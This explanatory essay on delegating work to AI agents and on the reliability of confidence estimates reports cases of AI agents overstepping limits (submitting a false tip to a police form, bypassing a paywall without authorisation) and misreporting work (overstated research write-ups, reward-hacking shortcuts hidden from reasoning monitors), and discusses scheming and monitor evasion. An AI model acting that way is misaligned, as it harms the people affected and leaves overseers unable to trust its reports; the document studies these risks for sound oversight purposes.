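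- Uncertainty is how ambiguous the situation is and how likely the task is to succeed.
- Reversibility is how far people can undo the effects.
- Verifiability is how easily people can check the result. Software can check a formal proof, so it matters little who wrote it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or expensive review.

Whoever delegates a task to an agent also chooses whether to watch it continuously, review its work at intervals, or step in when a particular event occurs. Tomašev and colleagues point out that checking high-stakes work can cost so much that a human worker is cheaper.

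### Four levels of autonomy

A simple scheme gives each kind of action one of four levels: the agent may act, act and report, act only after asking, or not act at all. Suppose an agent handles a small company's correspondence and is right 95% of the time about every action it proposes. The user needs half a minute to read a report and two minutes to consider a request for approval, and overlooks one mistake in ten either way. Mistakes cost the following:

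- A bad edit to a draft takes 1 minute to fix, because the user reads the draft before it goes out.
- A wrongly moved meeting costs 4 minutes if the user spots it in a report and 60 if nobody notices.
- A wrong price sent to a customer costs 300 minutes, and a report afterwards doesn't help.
- A wrong change to a supplier's bank details costs 50,000 minutes, or about 100 working days.

The table gives the average time each level takes, in minutes. The figures in the last column apply only if the user makes no mistakes when working alone.

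| Action | Act | Act and report | Ask first | Not permitted (the user does it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Move an internal meeting | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Send a price to a customer | 15 | 15.5 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 2,500 | 2,500 | 252 | 10 |

The agent is equally reliable at all four actions, but the best level of authority is different for each. It can edit freely because it has to ask before sending. A check just before the irreversible step also catches mistakes in the earlier, reversible steps.

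The agent's confidence also affects how much authority to delegate. Sending a price without asking is cheaper only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.7%, so an overconfident agent could easily send one when it should have asked.

It is safer to let low confidence reduce an agent's autonomy than to let high confidence expand it. For example, an agent that is allowed to make edits can ask about one when it is unsure, but it needs the user's approval to send a message, however confident it is. Software can enforce this by withholding access to the mail server until the user approves. An overconfident agent can then do only the damage that its permissions allow. The drawback is that a reliable agent will keep asking until somebody reviews its record and gives it more authority.

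### Choosing a check from recorded results

The costs and error rates in this example are invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for this in *READY or Not*. They run an agent on representative cases, find the cheapest review rule that meets a chosen reliability target, and then test that rule on cases they did not use to choose it.

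The procedure was tested on 750 medical audits with 16 agent systems. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record and gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and the review rule determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%. Since the two were almost equally accurate alone, this difference probably comes from how well the rule for selecting cases to review could identify each system's mistakes. A 76% target is low for medical work, so the result is more useful for comparing the systems than for deciding whether to deploy either one.

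### Reports that overstate the work

Letting an agent act and report works only if the reports reveal its mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the agents' reports often didn't reveal their mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

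Both agents suggested otherwise in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models recognised this in their reasoning, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

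Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. They conclude that either way, a person would have to check all the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. Newer models had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra, for example, based its method on the original paper, which it had apparently memorised, without saying so.

In the correspondence example, suppose the agent's reports left out half of its mistakes about meetings. The average time lost by acting and reporting would rise from 1.0 to 2.2 minutes, almost as much as by asking first. A report is more trustworthy if it comes from records that the agent doesn't write, such as the calendar's change log or a full list of training runs.

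The quality of an agent's work also limits how much an organisation can delegate to it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's standard for employees.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in ordinary use. Much of its evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default needs the user's approval for each action. New users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

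Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if their habits stayed the same.

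Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but complex tasks also present more occasions to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first.

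### The cost of asking too often

Every question an agent asks delays the work and takes up the user's attention. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each approval takes half a minute, approving them all takes more than eight hours, while approving only the irreversible ones takes about four minutes. The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude classified each action on its own and couldn't always tell real work from a test. Some reversible mistakes also do lasting harm because nobody notices them in time.

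Too many requests can also make each approval less useful. In the correspondence example, the user overlooks one mistake in ten. If hundreds of requests a day led the user to approve without reading and overlook nine in ten, the average loss from wrong prices would be 13.5 minutes per message, compared with 15 if the agent never asked. The approval step would still cause delays but give little protection. Tomašev and colleagues compare this limit to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise well. For agents, the limit is how many a person can oversee without tiring and missing errors.

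Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules. Its data also don't measure how carefully users read each request, so they can't show how much protection is lost when actions are approved automatically. The argument is sound for the many actions that are easy to undo. It is weaker for a payment or a message to a customer, because interrupting the agent afterward is too late.

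### People may not delegate less when the risk is higher

A company could leave these choices to each user, assuming that people will handle risky actions themselves. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, tested this assumption with 73 undergraduates, who carried out 16 tasks that involved reading, creating, updating and deleting records in a website management program. Fifty of the students had an AI assistant that could do the tasks for them, and the researchers told half of those 50 to use it as much as possible.

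Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task, although deleting is riskier. The differences between kinds of task were not statistically significant. Use varied much more from student to student, and this accounted for about half of the variation. Even some students who were told to rely on the assistant hardly used it.

A count of messages can't show whether people gave more careful instructions for deletions, and Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive. The students also had little to lose from a mistaken deletion in a program built for the study. But the result gives designers no reason to expect that users will choose to delegate less when the risk is higher. The researchers recommend adding previews, confirmation steps and ways to undo changes for actions taken through the assistant, with protections at least as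 strong as those for someone who clicks the buttons by hand.

### Whether an action will work and whether it is allowed

An agent can be certain that an action will succeed but have no good reason to think it is permitted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

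Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

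The tip was also false, so a rule against false statements would have stopped it too. Another case isolates the question of permission better. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude requested an access token for an online dashboard and used it to get vote totals that are normally sold for a fee. The totals were public information and the method worked, but no person had authorised it. A perfectly calibrated estimate of the request's chance of success would not have helped, because the request was likely to succeed.

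When permission is in doubt, a higher chance of success can make an action more dangerous. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the user has no right to some data, and that taking it without permission does 100 units of harm. If the attempt has a 50% chance of working, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100, or 20. If it has a 99% chance, the expected harm is almost 40. A system that asks for permission only when its chance of success is low will therefore go ahead without asking in the second case, where the expected harm is higher.

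An agent can often find out whether an action will work by reading documentation or trying it on a copy. It can learn whether the action is allowed only from an instruction, a policy or someone with the authority to decide. The Philadelphia instructions listed what was forbidden and left everything else open. If they had listed what was permitted and required the agent to ask about anything else, it would have had to ask before using the form. Lists of permitted actions lead to more questions, so they suit work on public websites and payments better than work on a folder of drafts.

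Tomašev and colleagues warn that current AI agents are like employees who carry out any instruction within a certain range without thinking about it, and that for these agents the range includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. When one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. They want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context, and to question it or ask a person.

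After these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Without that access, an agent has no opportunity to misuse a website, whatever it believes about its permissions.

### Beliefs, values and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) put these considerations into a mathematical framework in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. A person who delegates can be uncertain about how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's own, and which options and situations are open to it (its "reach").

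Suppose first that only beliefs differ. The person should be willing to delegate every possible decision exactly when they "totally trust" the agent, which means that for every quantity X and every threshold t:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

The condition for delegating is that whenever the person learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, they come to expect at least t too. Overconfidence breaks this condition. If an agent gives 90% to events that the person would still put at 70% after learning the agent's estimate, the person shouldn't let it take a bet that needs an 80% chance to be worthwhile.

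If the agent's values can also differ from the person's, delegating every decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, for every pair of actions, the agent must prefer whichever one the person would prefer if they knew the agent's beliefs and values. This requirement amounts to nearly perfect alignment. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible actions is wide enough.

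One example shows how better information can fail to make up for different values. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. Alice can open it and receive the contents, or leave it and get 0. Opening is worth 2 on average, so if she decides herself, she always opens it. She could instead let Bob decide, after he learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he shared her values, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her on average.

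But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens it when she would want it closed and sometimes leaves it closed when she would want it open. The average then falls to 1.92, and Alice does better alone, even though Bob's probabilities for the contents are still perfectly calibrated.

Reach can affect whether to delegate even when the person and the agent have identical beliefs and values. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, which are worth an average of 0.67 each if she opens only the ones worth opening. Bob has access to the same three and two better ones, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice should let Bob act for her even if he charges 1 per box. Greater reach can also do harm, because an agent with more options can get into worse situations. For example, it might enter high-stakes automated negotiations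 or use methods of manipulation that a person wouldn't have.

Delegating a narrow set of decisions is much easier to justify, and may not need good calibration. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance of rain on days when it always rains and 40% on days when it never does. A person who knows only that it rains on half of all days can let this agent decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the agent buys only on rainy days. If it costs 90 cents, the agent never buys, and the person wouldn't either. Although the agent is badly underconfident, the person does at least as well on average by using it as by ignoring it, at any ticket price.

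Comparing an agent's confidence with results addresses only the uncertainty about its beliefs. It doesn't show what the agent will do with an accurate forecast, or which new situations its access will create. Restricting the agent's permissions directly limits what it can affect, which helps even when nobody is sure about its values.

The framework assumes that people and agents pursue consistent goals and weigh probabilities correctly. Real AI systems may not, and Herrmann and colleagues expect this to make delegation harder to justify. They also suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results. That suits small, frequent decisions but becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

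### The largest decisions

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the most extreme case, in which people hand AI systems virtually all the work of developing safer successors, managing other serious risks and making strategic decisions. It calls this full deference. People could then no longer rely on stopping the systems if they turned out to have bad motives.

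The essay sets two conditions. The systems must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also be aligned, competent and wise on work that is very hard to check, such as research with no clear measure of success. A loyal system with poor judgement would fail the second condition.

Confidence estimates provide little evidence on either condition. Measuring calibration takes graded cases, and it may be years before anyone can grade a strategic decision. A scheming system could also report its confidence honestly on everything people can check and mislead them about the rest. Critch and Krueger raised this danger in their early case for calibrated reports. Behavioural tests can mislead in the same way if the system recognises that it is being tested. Requiring a person to approve the plan doesn't solve the problem, because that person can't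 judge it well.

In an essay, Redwood Research argues that people may have to defer to AI systems anyway, because avoiding it will become less practical as the systems improve. It hopes the first systems will be good enough to improve the alignment and judgement of the next ones. It puts the chance that the systems manage the risks successfully, given a good start, above 90%, with a question mark after the figure. That is a guess, and it leaves out the hardest part, which is getting a good start. Redwood also describes deferring in a rush as hugely risky and would much prefer more time for safety work.

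It also describes intermediate steps. People could defer fully on some tasks while keeping close control of others. They could also start with systems that are only just capable enough, since these are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. If such systems were safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems could safely take them over.

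## When confidence estimates stop being reliable

A confidence score can pass every test before deployment and still mislead people afterwards. The system may face cases unlike those it was tested on, someone may craft inputs to fool it, or the model may have learned in training that high scores are rewarded more than accurate ones.

### Cases unlike the ones in testing

Plaut cites a study in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He argues that developers can't prevent such distribution shift by training on more kinds of cases, because the world keeps changing. Some new cases are also ambiguous in ways the training data can't settle. For example, if a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter, nothing in its training indicates whether it may break a vase that is now in the way.

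Recalibration doesn't solve this problem, because the correction depends only on the score. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on the developer's test questions when its raw score is 95%, so the software is adjusted to report 80%. On an unfamiliar subject, the model might be right only 55% of the time at the same raw score. The software still reports 80%, so a company that accepts these answers expects 20 errors in every 100 and gets 45.

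In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on shifted data, such as images with more and more blur or noise. Calibration got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used, and good calibration on familiar data didn't reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well for small shifts, but ensembles did better for larger ones. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar cases.

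Language models have similar problems. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that overconfidence was the main failure on unfamiliar data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two versions of a method for estimating confidence. One was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities on other mathematics tasks. It relied on a relationship between token probability and agreement among answers, and that relationship seems to differ between datasets. The other version, which learned more of the estimate from data, transferred better. When it was transferred between groups of languages, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

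Training a model to state its confidence can help on new subjects too. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics, then tested them on graduate-level science and trivia. On both, its method had the lowest ECE and Brier score of those compared. These results don't rule out Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence on unfamiliar subjects follows consistency more than accuracy. Calibration training can also make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, one such method lowered accuracy on five standard benchmarks by an average of 21.3 percentage points when the training and test data differed. The paper's own method caused almost no change in two models and minor losses in two others.

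For agents, the shift can occur outside the model. Lin and colleagues point out that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing environments, which a model can't estimate by examining itself. If a search tool starts returning outdated pages, the agent may be as confident as before but wrong much more often.

### How conformal guarantees lapse

Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as the labelled ones. If the new cases are harder, more of their scores exceed the threshold, and the prediction sets leave out the right answer more often.

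A bound in *C-GRPO* (2026) limits the damage by the total variation distance between the old and new cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In the usual form of the bound:

coverage on new cases ≥ coverage on old cases − distance

Suppose a method has 90% coverage on familiar cases, and 20% of new cases come from an unfamiliar subject. The distance between the familiar and new distributions is then at most 0.2, so coverage can't fall below 70%. If the sets contain the right answer for half of the unfamiliar cases, actual coverage is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If every new case is unfamiliar, the distance can approach 1, and the bound no longer guarantees any coverage. *C-GRPO* tested a model calibrated on school mathematics with a coverage target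 of 88%. Coverage stayed well above the bound even on graduate-level science questions, though that is a much weaker result than meeting the target.

A guarantee can also fail when the questions and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the quantization, which is how coarsely the software stores the model's numbers to save memory. They tested eight small models with 12 combinations of these settings. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the target was 90% coverage. Average coverage was 90.2% when the labelled cases and the new cases used the same settings. When the new cases used a low temperature and the thresholds came from the 11 other combinations, coverage averaged 63.9%, and 50.8% with the worst choice of threshold.

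A lower temperature can remove the right answer from the prediction set. Suppose the threshold keeps every answer with a probability of at least 18%, and at a temperature of 1 a model gives the right answer 25% and a wrong one 75%. Both answers stay in the set. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives them 10% and 90%, so the right answer falls below the threshold.

Coverage fell much less on other tests. For the same low-temperature setting, coverage on common-sense questions averaged 82.7% with mismatched thresholds. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule to predict which changes would do the most harm, and some mismatches even raised coverage. Their experiments also don't cleanly separate the effects of the two settings, because most of the mismatched thresholds came from a different temperature. But an operator who changes either setting to save money should assume that the old guarantee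 no longer applies.

### What fresh data and wider margins can restore

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured what happens when someone chooses a threshold on one set of cases and uses it on another. Their system has a model judge which of two AI-written answers people would prefer, and it accepts only the judgements with low uncertainty. To keep errors among accepted judgements below 10%, it picks the most permissive threshold at which the labelled cases satisfy:

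errors + 1 ≤ 0.10 × accepted judgements

If the threshold accepts 500 labelled comparisons, for example, at most 49 of them may be wrong. The calculation adds 1 to the number of errors in case the next judgement is wrong.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B on three collections of comparisons. Each cell gives the share of judgements the system accepted, followed by the error rate among those accepted.

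| Threshold chosen on | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 51% / 10.0% | 67% / 3.5% | 51% / 9.0% |
| RewardBench | 98% / 19.3% | 98% / 9.8% | 98% / 20.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56% / 10.7% | 71% / 3.8% | 55% / 9.9% |

RewardBench is the easiest of the three for the judge. A threshold chosen there accepted nearly every judgement on the two harder sets, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and the error rate doubled. Thresholds from the harder sets were too cautious on RewardBench, so people would have had to review many judgements that the system could have handled. Thresholds transferred well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are about equally hard. Jung and colleagues also found that a modest change did little harm. When the answers came from different models than the labelled ones, their judges still met the chosen level of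 agreement with people in more than 90% of runs, with a small loss of coverage.

The most reliable remedy is to label cases from the new source and choose the threshold again, which may not take many labels. On MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-32B's judgements met the 10% limit on average with 50 labelled comparisons, though the system accepted only 35% of the judgements. With 200 labels it accepted 49%, close to the 51% it reached with 1,000.

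The labels used to set the threshold have to be accurate. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 10% of them at random, the system became much too strict and accepted only about 5% of judgements on MT-Bench. Being too strict is at least a safe way to fail. But if human labellers made the same mistakes as the model, its errors would be counted as correct and the threshold would be too lenient.

An operator who can't label new cases can give more weight to the old labelled cases that resemble them. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does this. For a new legal question, for example, it relies more on similar labelled questions. In tests on MMLU, the method's coverage was more reliable than that of standard conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. Weighting can't help much if nothing in the old data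 resembles the new case.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested thresholds for detecting hallucinations as the mix of cases changed. The standard method roughly met its target on average, but its results varied more between tests than those of an adapted method. Adapting the threshold can therefore matter to an operator who deploys a system once, with one mix of cases, because the result may differ from the average.

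All these remedies depend on someone noticing the shift. A basic drift check compares the scores from one period to the next. If 60% of cases scored above 90% last month and 75% of 1,000 cases do this week, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The check needs no labels, but it can't establish whether accuracy has changed. It works worst when the right answers change. If a tax rate changes overnight, a model may keep giving the old rate with the same confidence, so its scores don't move. The problem shows up only in graded cases, which is another reason to keep up random audits. Detectors that examine the inputs may miss shifts too, as some well-known ones did in Plaut's CoinRun test.

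An operator can also allow a wider margin in advance. Doula and Mühlhäuser calculated a separate threshold for each of 12 known combinations of settings and used the most cautious one for all of them. This restored the target coverage for nearly every model and test, but the sets contained more answers. This kind of margin covers only the changes that somebody thought to include, and nobody can list all the subjects that users might raise.

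### Inputs designed to mislead

A crafted input can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Plaut treats inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards as a kind of distribution shift, but a person who wants to mislead a system searches for the cases on which it fails. A calibration figure is an average over cases that nobody chose to make the system fail, so it provides little information about the cases such a person would find.

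Suppose a company pays invoices automatically when its model is at least 95% confident that they are genuine, and 99% of the invoices paid this way are genuine. The 1% error rate applies to invoices from ordinary suppliers. A fraudster who finds one false invoice that scores above 95% can send others like it, and the error rate on those is 100%. The company's overall error rate would hardly change, because there would be only a few false invoices among thousands of real ones.

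If outputs with high confidence skip review, outsiders have a reason to raise the system's confidence. The risk is greatest where an outsider both writes the input and gains from the result, as with invoices, job applications and refund requests. It is much smaller when an employee asks a model to summarise the company's own documents. In the riskier cases, high confidence shouldn't remove the basic checks. For example, the company might require a person to approve every payment to a new account and every payment above a fixed sum, whatever the confidence score.

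Random audits help here because the sender can't influence which cases they cover. If people check 5% of high-confidence invoices and a fraudster sends 50 false ones, there is a 92% chance that they check at least one of them. They have only a 5% chance of checking a single large false invoice, so audits can't replace the limit on payments.

Someone could also lower the system's confidence on enough harmless cases to fill the review queue, leaving people less time for other cases. The company can reduce this risk by limiting each sender's share of the queue.

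### When an accurate report costs the model reward

A confidence report is good evidence only if the model has no incentive to misstate it. Training can create such an incentive by accident, and a small one can be enough. With the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used, a model that states a confidence of q when its true chance of being right is p loses (q − p)² on average, compared with stating p. Suppose the training process also adds 0.1 whenever the model states at least 90%, perhaps because those answers skip a check that sometimes rejects them. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the model then loses 0.04 by stating 90% and gains 0.1. Exaggerating increases the total reward for every answer with a true chance between about 58% and 90%. A model that learned this would state 90% for all of them, so its stated confidence would not show which were more likely to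 be right.

Google found that training pressure can have a similar effect on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to score well without really doing the task, was accidentally applied to the reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

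Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), but someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Mentions stayed about constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The run with the penalty was small and didn't contribute to any production model. At the end of it, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so the reasoning remained useful to a monitor, though less so than before.

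A penalty that doesn't target shortcuts can also have this effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing very differently from how it wrote before the training. The models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described real attempts to solve the problem. This may be because the original model would have described an honest attempt, so text of that kind incurred a smaller penalty.

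The same thing could happen to confidence reports. This is an inference, because these experiments measured what models wrote about shortcuts, not how sure they said they were. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer ones without hedges, training could teach the model to leave out its doubts while they continue to affect what it does. A missing caveat would then no longer be a sign that the model had no doubts. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding confidence only for how well it matches graded results. Google cites its own finding as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

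A probe that estimates confidence from a model's activations, rather than its words, may also become unreliable if developers reward the model for a good probe score. Training could then change the activations without making the answers any better.

Deliberate misreporting would be harder to deal with. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his methods to help train an agent to cooperate, not to catch one that doesn't. He also describes the move from supervised to unsupervised work as a distribution shift, since an agent that behaves well only under supervision would change its behaviour at that point. Calibration measured under supervision wouldn't reveal that change.

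Some models already have considerable control over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of this ability that didn't exist when Google released the model. This suggests that developers can release a model with this ability without knowing it, though a high score doesn't mean that the model misreports anything.

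### Rewarding honest reports separately

If a model loses reward by admitting a fault, one remedy is to reward the admission separately from the answer. OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it was unsure. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for the admission. In Google's run, by contrast, the model could lose reward by mentioning a shortcut.

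The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke hallucination, disobedience, reward hacking and scheming. On average, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved and how often it then confessed. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those. The model often confessed honestly even before much of this training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly.

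A confession doesn't prevent the failure it describes, and a model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't detect. Confessions are therefore better suited to revealing a broken rule or a faked test result than a confident false belief, which is the main concern with calibration. The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. This is plausible for obvious misbehaviour, where a false account has to fit all the evidence the judge can see, but less certain for a capable model whose judge can't check the work.

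### A separate predictor as a safeguard

Another approach is to ignore the acting system's confidence and have a separate predictor estimate the chance of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory of such a safeguard. A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of theories about how the world works, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as data arrive. Before the agent acts, the predictor calculates how likely the action is to cause harm under each theory. The safeguard blocks the action if the risk is too high.

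Averaging over the theories isn't cautious enough. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and the predictor has three theories:

- The folder is a spare copy (probability 90%, chance of harm 0.01%).
- People use it occasionally (probability 9%, chance of harm 0.1%).
- It holds the only copy of the customer records (probability 1%, chance of harm 60%).

The average risk is about 0.6%, so a 1% limit on average risk would allow the deletion. The safeguard blocks it because it uses the risk under the worst theory that is still plausible, which is 60%.

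The theory also gives a way to decide what counts as plausible. If the true theory is on the list and the predictor updates correctly, then for any small number δ:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × its starting probability

If the true theory starts with a probability of 10% and δ is 5%, the floor is 0.5%. A safeguard that considers every theory above 0.5% then has at least a 95% chance of always including the true one. This holds even when the data source changes, which is when conformal guarantees stop applying.

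A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" built on similar principles. It would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own in the world. It could be used to block dangerous actions by other systems. Because it would have no goals, it would have no reason to bias its estimates to get an agent's action approved or blocked. Developers would still have to avoid introducing other reasons for bias during training.

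One serious objection is that nobody can list every theory about the real world and update each one exactly. A practical system would need a neural network to approximate the calculation, but the bound doesn't cover errors in the approximation, and the network could itself be overconfident on unfamiliar cases. The safeguard can also be too cautious. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million, the floor falls to one in 20 million. At that level, some strange theory will predict disaster for almost any action, so the safeguard will block nearly everything.

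The guarantee also fails if the true theory is missing from the list, and more data can then make the predictor more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose its only theories are that an action fails 1% of the time or 5% of the time. The action actually never fails from Monday to Saturday but fails 20% of the time on Sundays, for an average of 2.9%. With enough records, the predictor becomes almost certain of the 5% theory, because it fits them better. On Sundays, even its most cautious estimate is 5%, a quarter of the true risk.
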